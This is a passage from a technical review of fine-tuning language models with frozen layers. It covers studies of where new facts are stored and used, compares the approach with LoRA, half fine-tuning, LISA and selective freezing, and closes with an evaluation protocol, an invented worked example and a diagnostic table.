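The freezing experiment used 20 facts and one wording for each type of fact. Feng and colleagues report it only for OLMo-7b, so the exact cut-off may not apply to other models. The result also depends on the learning rate. At $10^{-5}$ instead of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, OLMo-7b still learned the facts but was much worse at the inferences. After full fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B could also make both kinds of inference, though less well and only at some learning rates.

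### Swapping fine-tuned weights into the original model

Freezing some layers shows whether a model can store a fact in the others. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) tested which weights a model relies on after ordinary fine-tuning. They trained every layer, then copied selected trained weights into the original model.

Their method can use different weights at each token. For component $c$ at token position $t$, the combined model uses

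$$\tilde{\theta}_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{original}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

The researchers choose the switches $\gamma_c(t)$, so they can, for example, process "Brad Pitt" with the fine-tuned weights and the rest of the sentence with the original ones. Later tokens can still attend to whatever the model computed at "Brad Pitt". Causal tracing, by contrast, replaces a hidden state, which overwrites everything the model had computed up to that point.

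The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights on 1,000 invented films, each with two actors. They then gave the models prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the five most likely next tokens.

Using the fine-tuned weights at only two positions, the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, almost matched the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two positions left accuracy close to zero, about the same as in the original model.

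When fine-tuned weights process the actor's name, they can enrich the residual stream with information about the co-star. When they process the last token, they can retrieve the co-star even if the original weights processed the name. The researchers call this recall. For some models and sentences, either enrichment or recall was enough for good results, but neither alone did as well as both together. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment, and it was the only model that still did fairly well with fine-tuned weights everywhere except the last token. The other three scored close to zero in that setup.

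These experiments swapped the weights of all layers at a position, so they do not show how deep in the model each process happens. A further test examined the depth of recall. A model trained on "Tom Cruise starred with Josh Hartnett" usually can't complete the same fact in reverse. The researchers therefore trained one model on a single direction, so it learned the kind of sentence but not the answer, and another on both directions. They then copied weights from the second model into the first at the last token only.

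In Gemma and Llama, copying only the feed-forward blocks and the matrix that writes attention's result to the residual stream, both in the last quarter of the layers, recovered most of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This is good evidence that the last quarter can hold what a model needs to recite a new fact. But recall also needed attention that had already adapted to this kind of sentence, both at the actor's name and at the last token. If the lower layers are frozen, the model can only use its original attention in those layers.

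The results were similar for invented actors and for real films with reshuffled casts. In a more natural test, which used 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films and five rewordings of each, enrichment and recall were each weaker on their own, but together they still nearly matched full fine-tuning in Gemma. Nief and colleagues tested only direct recall, not two-hop questions, so their results don't establish whether the model can use a fact stored in the last quarter of its layers for more than direct recall.

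### Rote associations and usable facts

The wording of the training data can matter more than the choice of layers. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) taught models about invented countries, their capitals and the animals those capitals were famous for, such as Andoria, Copperton and the lion.

The same facts appeared in two versions. The plain version stated each fact directly, in ten wordings. The indirect version never directly linked the two halves of a fact. A real-world equivalent would be "London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue. The capital of France is green." Since all three cities appear in the text with France, counting which words occur together isn't enough to pick out Paris.

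The table shows how LLaMA 3 8B did after training on each version. Every prompt included five example questions and answers.

| Test | Plain statements | Indirect statements |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Question in reverse (which city is famous for its lions?) | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison (which city's animal runs faster?) | 65.0% | 84.0% |
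| Two-hop question | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Both models answered the direct questions perfectly, so that test did not show a difference between them. A larger model did not solve the problem either. LLaMA 3 70B scored 35.0% on two-hop questions when trained with LoRA on plain statements and 91.2% when trained on indirect ones.

Zhang and colleagues argue that plain statements mostly teach a model which words occur together. They checked this with two ratios, shown here with a real fact:

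$$\frac{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}{p(\text{London} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})} \qquad \frac{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is not})}$$

A model that knows the fact should do well on both. After plain statements, the models strongly preferred the right city to others, but they were about as likely to name it after "is not" as after "is", even with ten wordings of each fact.

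To find where each kind of learning was stored, Zhang and colleagues undid the weight changes one layer at a time, once from the bottom up and once from the top down, and noted when accuracy fell. After training on indirect statements, accuracy on both direct questions and multiple choice depended on the lowest third of the layers. After training on plain statements, multiple-choice accuracy still depended on the lowest third, but accuracy on direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers. The researchers conclude that the lowest third holds usable facts and the middle layers hold rote associations between words.

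It would be natural to respond by training only the lowest third. The researchers tried this and found that it hardly helped. They also tried a method they call active forgetting, which has three steps:

1. Train all layers on the plain statements until the model has learned them.
2. Reset the upper two thirds to their original weights, which removes most of the rote associations.
3. Train all layers again on the same text.

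A model that can already predict the training text has little left to learn from it. The reset makes its predictions wrong again, so the lower layers continue learning. The table compares the methods on LLaMA 3 8B. MQuAKE-T is a set of real facts that had recently been added to Wikipedia.

| Training on plain statements | Multiple choice, invented facts | Two-hop, invented facts | Two-hop, MQuAKE-T |
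|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 58.2% | 38.8% | 61.3% |
| Only the lowest third | 51.2% | 40.5% | 59.6% |
| Active forgetting | 71.3% | 51.2% | 66.2% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that rote associations can form in almost any layer. If only the lower layers are trained, the associations form there and again leave the model with little to learn. Undoing weight changes after training therefore shows where the model stored the facts in that run, but it is a poor guide to which layers to train in the next one.

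Active forgetting needs a second round of full training, so it uses more compute, and it improved results much less than rewriting the text as indirect statements, which raised two-hop accuracy on MQuAKE-T to 74.6%. But rewriting ordinary documents this way takes work and may require another language model. The researchers did not test indirect statements with frozen layers, so it is unclear whether they would help when only the last quarter of the layers is trained.

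### Moving a fact to where the model can use it

A model that fails a two-hop question may still contain the information needed to answer it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested this by moving information between layers. They fine-tuned models on biomedical and academic facts that the models almost never knew beforehand. For example, one pair of facts was that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets it. They then asked the models for a drug that targets a gene expressed in embryos. Answering this requires combining two new facts, whereas the models in the experiments of Feng and colleagues combined a new fact with an old one.

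After LoRA training on 1,000 biomedical facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B could recite 99.8% of them but answered only 7.8% of the chained questions. The researchers then used a method called self-patching:

1. Run the chained question through the model and save the hidden state at the first entity ("embryo") after one layer.
2. Run the same question again, but put the saved state in place of the entity's hidden state at a different layer.
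3. Let the model continue as usual and check its answer.

Self-patching adds no outside information, since the state comes from the same model and the same question. The researchers tried every pair of layers and counted a question as solved if any pair gave the right answer. By this measure, accuracy rose from 7.8% to 44.0%. For the five other models they tested, accuracy at least doubled in every case, and on the academic facts it at least tripled in most cases.

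The most useful states came from early or late layers, and they helped when moved to the middle. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores facts in layers where the model can recite them, but that the facts don't reach the middle layers, where the model combines facts, in a usable form. Moving a late state to the middle also lets more layers process it. If the model finds the gene only near the top, moving that result to the middle leaves enough layers to look up the drug.

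The researchers acknowledge that 44.0% is an upper limit, because they needed the right answer to know which pair of layers worked. With 28 layers there are 784 pairs, and some may succeed by luck. In a control, they inserted the state from an unrelated question, which raised accuracy to 15.0%. But they inserted that state only into the layer it came from, so the control had far fewer chances to succeed. The benefit of moving the right information is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 15.0% and 44.0%.

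Larger models can recover much of the loss by writing out their reasoning. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason in two steps raised its accuracy on chained questions from 12.4% to 39.0%, compared with 50.4% for self-patching. In the 1.5B model, the same instruction raised accuracy only to 13.2%. Writing down the intermediate answer turns a chained question into two direct ones, which the model can already answer.

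### A training penalty that aligns the layers

Dai and colleagues turned their finding into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD). It adds a penalty that pulls an entity's hidden state in a middle layer towards its state in a later one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{mid}} - h_i^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}$$

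Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the entity's name, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The program treats $h_i^{\text{late}}$ as fixed, so the penalty changes the middle state to match the late one. The researchers took the middle state from a layer halfway up the model and the late state from a layer three quarters of the way up. The training data contained only single facts, with no chained questions.

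| Model | Chained questions, ordinary training | Chained questions, LRSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

The models still recited about 98% of the facts, so the method improved their answers to chained questions without weakening their recall. All 12 comparisons, three for each model, favoured LRSD. But even the best model failed more than 80% of the chained questions.

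The reason for the gain is less certain. In early tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers also reversed the method by pulling layer 18 towards the earlier layer 11. Accuracy on chained questions still rose, from 10.2% to 15.9%, although the model recited slightly fewer facts. If the method worked only by bringing facts down from the layers that store them, reversing it should not have helped. Making the layers more alike may be useful in itself, or the early layers may also hold useful information, as the self-patching results suggest.

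LRSD does not combine well with freezing the lower layers. Its penalty can only change weights at or below the middle layer, because the late state is fixed. If an engineer trains only the last quarter of the layers, the penalty does nothing. If they train the last half, it can change at most one layer.

These gains can come late in training, which also makes it harder to protect old facts. In runs that taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for one question at a time, the model could recite them after about 11 epochs on average. It learned to answer the chained question in a third of the runs, after about 17 epochs. Stopping as soon as the model can recite its training data may therefore be too early, but training for longer may do more damage to old facts. Extra training also doesn't always help. When the model learned 1,000 facts at once, its accuracy on chained questions stayed flat after it had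 memorised them.

### What the model needs before fine-tuning

Choosing different layers to train won't help if the model lacks the upstream and downstream components that an inference needs. To test how models acquire these components, Feng and colleagues invented a new kind of inference. They assigned an animal to each city and taught OLMo-7b made-up facts such as "John Doe dax Tokyo", each of which implied a second fact linking the person to the city's animal.

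The order of the training data affected how well models could draw inferences from new facts. Feng and colleagues trained some models on facts and then their implications, some on both mixed together, and some on the implications first. All of them learned the training data. The researchers then taught the models facts about new people and tested them on the implications of those facts, which they had not taught. The models that had seen implications first did much worse. Feng and colleagues explain that a model learns to draw an inference when it is trained on a conclusion that follows from a fact it already knows. If it sees the conclusion first, it can only memorise it.

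They could also transfer this ability between models by adding the weight changes from learning the implications to a model that had learned different facts about the same people. The average rank of the implications of those different facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, they added the changes from a model that had learned the implications without the facts, and the rank only improved to 8.38.

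For fine-tuning on a specialised kind of fact, this suggests including worked inferences for some of the facts, either after the facts or mixed in with them. It is also a reason to be careful with freezing, since learning a new kind of inference may require changes to several layers.

A model can also build on some of the facts it already knows better than on others. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They trained models to associate Paris with "crab", without mentioning continents, and tested whether the models gave Munich the same label.

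Across 70 relations and 11 models, accuracy on the original relation correlated moderately with success (0.63 to 0.74 within each model). The accuracy of a linear probe at reading the original answer from the model's hidden state at the place's name correlated more strongly (0.87 to 0.92). An engineer could run such a probe before training to see which existing knowledge the new facts can build on. Mehri and Schütze trained all the weights, so their results don't show which layers to train.

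### Why the studies point to different layers

Three of the four main studies suggest that reciting a fact is a poor test of whether a model can use it. The fourth, by Nief and colleagues, suggests that a model can retrieve the same fact in more than one way. The studies point to different layers partly because they used different interventions and tested the models on different tasks.

| Study | Intervention | New facts needed per inference | Measure of success | Where the new facts were |
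|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Froze layers during training | One | Rank among 20 answers | First 24 or last 8 layers, depending on the inference |
| Nief and colleagues | Copied weights after full training | None tested | Answer among the top five tokens | Entity and last token; for recall, largely the last quarter |
| Zhang and colleagues | Undid weight changes after full training | Two | Accuracy | Lowest third if usable, middle layers if rote |
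| Dai and colleagues | Moved hidden states after LoRA training | Two | Exact answer | Early and late layers, but needed in the middle |

The studies disagree most sharply over whether facts in the upper layers are usable. Zhang and colleagues found usable facts only in the lowest third, while Feng and colleagues found that the last 8 layers alone supported one kind of inference very well. The number of new facts a question requires may explain part of this difference. To name the animal of Andoria's capital, the model needs one new fact to find Copperton and another to get from Copperton to the lion. If Feng and colleagues are right, the first should be in the lower layers and the second in the upper ones. A model that can train only its lowest third could not store the second fact where it is needed, which would explain why training only those layers barely helped with two-hop questions.

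That can't be the whole explanation, because training only the lowest third also lowered multiple-choice scores, and each of those questions requires only one fact. Zhang and colleagues' account of rote learning fits this result better. The two studies also trained different parts of the model. The first 24 layers of OLMo-7b include the middle layers, while the lowest third of LLaMA 3 does not.

The measures also differ in difficulty. Feng and colleagues tested only whether the model preferred the right answer to 19 others, so a rank of 0 does not mean it would have produced the answer unprompted. Dai and colleagues required the model to write exactly the right answer. Their low scores and the near-perfect ranks in OLMo-7b are therefore less contradictory than they look.

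For new facts, these results support training just the last quarter of the layers only if the model needs to state the facts directly or reach them as the last step of an inference. If it must also reason further from them, training should include the lower and middle layers. Since that removes most of the compute saving from freezing, LoRA on every layer is a more natural way to reduce the resources training needs. LoRA may still leave the model less able to use the facts. In Dai and colleagues' runs on one question at a time, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59% of chained questions after full fine-tuning and 33% after LoRA, though LLaMA-3.2-1B did about equally well with both.

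## Testing a frozen-layer run against its alternatives

A frozen-layer run can look good only because it is compared with a bad run. Full fine-tuning at too high a learning rate does so much damage that almost any restriction on training seems to help. Before crediting freezing with a good result, an engineer should compare it with other ways of saving resources or protecting old facts. The table gives the compute per step of five alternatives on a 32-layer model, using the formulas for the layers alone and assuming that attention holds a third of the layers' weights. Training only the last 8 layers takes 50% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

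| Alternative | What changes during training | Compute per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate | Every weight, in smaller steps | 100% |
| LoRA on all layers | Small added matrices at every depth | about 67% |
| Half fine-tuning | A random half of the matrices in each layer | about 83% |
| LISA | The embeddings, the output matrix and two middle layers at a time | about 69% |
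| Freezing selected weights | Most of the feed-forward weights at every depth | about 89% |

### LoRA on every layer

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. They trained the model on programming or maths, then measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

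On about 100,000 programming instructions, LoRA at rank 256 solved as many new problems as full fine-tuning (about 50%) and forgot less. Lower ranks solved fewer new problems, 42% at rank 64 and 36% at rank 16 after four epochs. Accuracy on the old tests was 50.9% after LoRA at rank 64 and 41.4% after full fine-tuning. On maths instructions, however, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, which balanced learning and forgetting slightly better. LoRA also fell behind full fine-tuning when the training data reached billions of tokens.

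*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so its advantage isn't only that it learns less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA could forget more. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA still lost much of the model's performance in its original domain, and penalising changes to the weights recovered roughly 4 percentage points.

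Thinking Machines found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on typical instruction data under two conditions, one of which is that it is applied to every type of weight matrix, especially the feed-forward ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA on attention alone learned less than LoRA on the feed-forward blocks alone, although each added about 0.25 billion weights. This comparison was between types of matrix, so it doesn't show which depths to train.

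The second condition is enough capacity. Memorising a dataset takes roughly 1 bit per token at most, and the added weights should outnumber those bits. At rank 16, LoRA on all 32 layers of an 8-billion-weight model adds about 44 million weights, which is plenty for 10 million tokens. LoRA on only the last 8 layers adds about 11 million, barely above the 10 million or so bits the dataset could require.

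LoRA also needs a different learning rate from full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that, across 14 models, LoRA's best rate was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using one rate for both would make one of them look worse than it is. They measured how well the models learned the new data but didn't measure what the models forgot.

### Half fine-tuning and LISA

Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed half fine-tuning in *HFT*. The method freezes a random half of the weights in the layers. In each layer, it freezes two of the four attention matrices and either one or two of the three feed-forward matrices. It still trains the embeddings and output matrix.

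Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on a broad collection of instructions and compared several methods. The first column averages scores on six tests of general abilities, including maths and programming, and the second averages scores on three sets of factual questions.

| Training | General abilities | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| All weights | 41.0 | 14.7 |
| All weights, half the learning rate | 40.4 | 13.7 |
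| AutoFreeze | 40.2 | 16.1 |
| LISA | 41.2 | 17.2 |
| Half fine-tuning | 42.9 | 18.1 |
| LoRA | 38.0 | 22.2 |

LoRA kept almost all of the factual score but improved general abilities only about half as much as full fine-tuning did. Half fine-tuning beat full fine-tuning on both measures. The random choice of weights hardly affected the factual score, which ranged from 17.8 to 18.3 across five different choices.

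The factual scores may overstate how much knowledge the model lost, because they require an exact match with the expected answer. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2-13B scored 15.7, while the 7B model scored 22.9. The larger model seems unlikely to have stored fewer facts, so the form of the answers probably affected the scores.

Hui and colleagues also trained a chat model on eight tasks in turn. Its scores on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 10.2 points with full training, 8.3 when they froze every other layer, and 5.6 when they froze half of the matrices within each layer. These results are a reason to include half fine-tuning in a comparison, although freezing alternate layers is different from freezing an unbroken lower stack.

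Freezing the lower layers cut training time by 31.5%, while the formula predicts a 17% saving in compute. The difference may be because the optimizer also has fewer weights to update and the GPUs have fewer gradients to exchange.

Freezing the lower layers usually means freezing the embeddings too, which also complicates the comparison. When Hui and colleagues froze the embeddings and output matrix as well as half of the layer weights, the factual score fell from 18.1 to 13.7. They suggest that these matrices hold information relevant to world knowledge. But a run that kept training both matrices and froze more of the layer weights scored only 14.8, so the cause is unclear.

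In *LISA*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead changed which layers they trained during the run. Their method trains the embeddings and output matrix throughout, but only two randomly chosen middle layers at a time. After a set number of steps, it freezes those two and picks another two.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B used a peak of 23 GB of memory with either LISA or rank-128 LoRA, and 59 GB with full fine-tuning. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, LISA reached 4.94, full fine-tuning 4.75 and LoRA 4.45. Repeating LISA with other random choices of layers gave 4.92 and 4.89. On maths in the 70B model, full fine-tuning did better than LISA, scoring 67.1% against 61.1%.

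Pan and colleagues measured LISA steps 2.9 times as fast as full fine-tuning steps, while the compute formula predicts about 1.5. They used one example per batch, so updating the weights probably took up much of each full fine-tuning step. Their tests provide little evidence about forgetting, since MMLU scores for Llama-2-7B stayed within about half a point of the original with every method. Because LISA eventually changes every layer, it also lacks the unchanged hidden states and caching that a fixed cut-off allows.

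### Freezing selected weights in every layer

LoRA, half fine-tuning and LISA all freeze weights whose inputs can still change. Aguilar argues that a frozen unit is protected only if no trained weights feed into it.

In a direct test, Aguilar took an image model that could recognise everyday objects and trained it to read house numbers, freezing the 70% of its units that contributed most. Accuracy on the old objects was 57.3% when Aguilar cut the connections from trained units into frozen ones, but 5.6% with those connections left in place. Both versions read about 81% of the house numbers correctly. An isolated set of randomly chosen units kept only 8.7% accuracy on the old objects, so isolation wasn't enough by itself.

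Training one layer of a transformer affects the inputs to every layer above it through the residual stream. A frozen lower stack meets Aguilar's condition if the embeddings are frozen too. Its hidden states then stay the same for a given input, but the model's answers can still change.

Aguilar's language experiments left the connections open. Aguilar trained Qwen3-1.7B on 150 invented facts, each in four wordings, for 40 epochs. A fact counted as learned if the model ranked the right answer above nine alternatives when asked about it in new wording. The score for old tasks was the lowest of the model's accuracies on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25. The table shows averages over nine runs.

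| Weights frozen | Old tasks | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.577 | – |
| None | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| None, half the learning rate | 0.405 | 0.990 |
| Attention | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and a random 35% of feed-forward weights | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and the top 35% by drift-value | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Attention and the top 35% by Fisher score | 0.511 | 0.989 |

Drift-value estimates how much a change in one weight would disturb the model. If a matrix computes $y = Wx$, changing the weight $W_{ij}$ by $\delta$ changes the output $y_i$ by $\delta x_j$. The score is

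$$\pi_{ij} = r_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$ is the average squared input over a few sample texts, and $r_i$ measures how strongly the rest of the feed-forward block passes on a change in $y_i$. Twelve short prompts and one forward pass are enough to calculate it. The Fisher score uses squared gradients instead, so it needs backpropagation. The difference between the two results was too small to separate from chance.

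Aguilar chose a high learning rate, $10^{-4}$, to stress the model's old abilities. Halving it protected the old tasks better than freezing attention did, and the model still learned 99% of the facts. Halving the rate and freezing attention together gave about 0.49, almost as good as the best results at the original rate. Much of the apparent benefit of freezing therefore came from limiting the damage from the high learning rate. Hui and colleagues gained nothing by halving their rate, but they started from a much lower one, $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

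Across 15 combinations of settings, choosing weights by drift-value instead of at random recovered about a third of the loss that remained after freezing attention. Choosing the weights carefully helps more when a run does more damage. If freezing attention already prevents most of the loss, a scoring method is hardly worth the effort.

LoRA did slightly worse than selective freezing in the fairest comparison. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the original weights in the same number format, LoRA scored 0.572 on old tasks and selective freezing scored 0.625, while both learned about 99% of the facts. LoRA was also very sensitive to the learning rate. On Qwen3-1.7B, it learned 99% of the facts and scored 0.513 on old tasks at a rate of $10^{-4}$, but at five times that rate it learned only 16% and scored 0.241. The advice to use ten times the full fine-tuning rate for LoRA therefore applies only if the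 full fine-tuning rate is not already too high.

The number format can freeze weights by accident. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.04 are about 0.00024 apart, so an update of 0.0001 rounds back to the old value. Aguilar estimates that ordinary bf16 training at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ discards typical updates to about 35% of Qwen3-1.7B's feed-forward weights, and that halving the learning rate raises the share to 63%.

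The runs in the table avoided this by rounding at random, which preserves small updates on average. With ordinary rounding, freezing attention left 0.498 on old tasks instead of 0.356, a difference larger than the benefit of freezing attention. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, as standard mixed-precision training does, also avoids the problem.

Aguilar did not test freezing by depth, so these results can't help choose a cut-off layer. The old tasks were multiple-choice questions on common sense and school science, and did not test recall of individual facts. Selective freezing also saves little compute, because the frozen weights are scattered through matrices that keep training. It is therefore a better alternative to freezing whole layers for protecting old abilities than for saving money.

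### Building the tests

One overall score can't show whether freezing suits the purpose of a run. An engineer needs four separate sets of questions:

- The task test covers the format, style or skill that the fine-tuning should teach, using examples that are not in the training data.
- The old-fact test uses questions that the original model answers correctly. It should include facts the model knows less firmly, which a method such as SLiCK can identify, and facts about subjects that resemble the new ones. These suffer most.
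- The new-fact test asks about facts in the training data in wordings that the data doesn't use. Some questions about similar facts left out of training will show how often the model guesses correctly.
- The inference test combines new facts with facts the model already knows. It needs two-hop questions with the new fact as the first step and others with it as the last, because the choice of layers can affect them in opposite ways.

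The factual tests should use free-form answers, since multiple-choice scores can hide losses. Someone should also read a sample of the answers marked wrong, to catch correct ones in an unexpected form. If the fine-tuning adds no new facts, the last two tests are unnecessary.

Small tests can't detect small differences. For a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

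$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model scores 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so chance can easily move the score by 3.5 points either way. With 100 questions, it can move the score by about 8 points either way. Using the same questions for every run makes comparisons more precise, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others.

Each set should have two parts, one for choosing the settings and one for the final comparison. Otherwise some of the winning run's lead may come from luck on the questions used to select it.

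### Running the comparison

1. Score the original model on every test. Without this baseline, an engineer can't tell an old fact the model forgot from one it never knew.
2. Train with several cut-off layers. For a 32-layer model, freezing 0, 8, 16 and 24 layers is a reasonable start. Add LoRA on all layers, and half fine-tuning if old facts matter.
3. Try at least three learning rates for each option, each about three times the last. LoRA's range should be about ten times higher. Decide in advance how to choose between them, for example by taking the best old-fact score among runs that learn at least 90% of the new facts.
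4. Repeat the chosen settings with different random seeds, which change the order of the data and any random starting values.
5. Give every option the same total compute. Save checkpoints along the way and score those too, because a cheap run may reach its best result early.

The rule in step 3 matters because a run can keep old facts by learning little. Biderman and colleagues therefore plotted learning against forgetting for each length of training. An engineer can do the same with the checkpoints and compare methods where they have learned the same number of new facts.

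Step 4 uses the difference between two methods for each seed. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of seeds. With three seeds, the average difference must be at least 4.3 times its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level. With nine seeds, 2.3 times is enough.

All runs should use the same data, batch size and number format. The frozen weights should be identical before and after training. Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, can change them if the program only sets their gradients to zero. The hidden states at the cut-off layer should also match, apart from tiny rounding differences. If they don't, the embeddings may not have been frozen.

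### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company wants a 32-layer model to answer customers in a fixed format and learn 2,000 facts about its new products. It sets a compute budget equal to three epochs of full fine-tuning. Training only the last 8 layers takes half as much compute per epoch, so that run gets six epochs.

All the scores below are invented. They are averages over three seeds, at the learning rate that the rule in step 3 selected.

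| What is trained | Epochs | Task | Old facts | New facts | Inference, new fact first | Inference, new fact last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 35% | 90% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| All 32 layers | 3 | 88% | 79% | 94% | 48% | 42% |
| Last 24 layers | 3.6 | 88% | 80% | 94% | 46% | 43% |
| Last 16 layers | 4.5 | 88% | 83% | 93% | 21% | 49% |
| Last 8 layers | 6 | 87% | 82% | 92% | 3% | 50% |
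| LoRA on all layers | 4.5 | 88% | 85% | 92% | 43% | 40% |

A model fine-tuned only in its last 8 layers almost never draws a further conclusion from a new fact. If a customer asks which plug they need for a new kettle, the model may be able to recall that the kettle is sold only in Ireland and still fail to name the plug. Tests of only the task and the new facts miss this weakness and make the last 8 layers look like the obvious choice, because the model follows the format and recalls the product facts. On those tests, a checkpoint from the third epoch might do nearly as well with half the compute.

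Training the last 8 layers beat full fine-tuning on old facts by 6, 1 and 2 points with the three seeds. The average lead is 3 points with a standard error of 1.5, so it would have to be about 6.6 points to be convincing. LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 5, 6 and 7 points. Its average lead of 6 points has a standard error of only 0.6, so it is easily large enough to be convincing.

Suppose the company also tried full fine-tuning at a third of the learning rate, and the model kept 84% of the old facts but learned only 85% of the new ones. This run would fail the 90% rule, but reporting only its old-fact score would make it look almost as good as LoRA.

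LoRA on all layers is the best choice if customers will ask questions that build on the new facts. If they will only ask for the facts themselves, training the top 8 layers is enough. The model lost some old facts in both runs. In the run with 24 frozen layers, changes to the top 8 must have caused all of that loss, so freezing more layers is not an obvious remedy. Mixing old questions into the training data would be a better next step.

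Comparing five options at three learning rates takes 15 runs, and two more seeds for each option add 10. Training only the last 8 layers saves half a run's compute compared with full fine-tuning for the same number of epochs, so it would take 50 such runs to save as much compute as the comparison used. Shorter trials are risky because models learn new facts and lose old ones late in training. Someone with a single model to train could compare just three options: training the last 16 layers, LoRA on all layers and full fine-tuning.

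### Finding the cause of a bad result

A frozen-layer run can fail for reasons unrelated to freezing. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) ran about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Gemini 1.5 models. The models were poor at using new facts in multi-step reasoning, even when they could state those facts directly and had trained on similar reasoning problems.

The form of the data also made a large difference. After training on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. In the wider set of experiments, models learned facts much better from question-and-answer pairs than from articles, and numbers were harder to learn than categories. The full fine-tuning run is therefore the most useful control. If it fails in the same way as the frozen run, changing the cut-off layer is unlikely to help.

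| Pattern of scores | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Good recall of new facts, but inferences fail only in the frozen run | The trained layers are too late for the rest of the model to use the facts | Train lower and middle layers too, or use LoRA on all layers |
| Good recall, but inferences also fail after full fine-tuning | The data taught rote associations, or the learning rate is too high | Add worked inferences and indirect statements; try a lower rate |
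| Good task score, but lost old facts that return after brief retraining on other old questions | The model still has the facts but no longer retrieves them | Mix old questions into the training data |
| Good task score, but lost old facts that do not return | New facts interfere with similar old ones | Remove unneeded new facts, stop earlier or use self-distillation |
| Old facts intact, but few new facts learned | The run has changed the model too little | Raise the learning rate or train more layers, then compare again at equal learning |
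| New facts correct only in the training wording | The model has memorised sentences | Add question-and-answer pairs and more wordings |
| Poor task score in the frozen run, good after full fine-tuning | The task or its input needs changes below the cut-off | Lower the cut-off layer; for new tokens, train their embeddings |
| Poor scores on every test, including old facts | The learning rate is probably far too high | Cut the rate by a factor of three to ten before changing the layers |
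| Multiple-choice scores hold, but free answers get worse | The model recognises answers it no longer produces | Check the answer format, then retrain briefly on old questions |
| Hidden states differ at the cut-off layer | Something below it is still training | Check for shared embeddings, weight decay and the freezing settings |
| Seeds differ more than cut-off layers do | The test is too small or has too few runs | Add questions and seeds, or choose the cheaper option |
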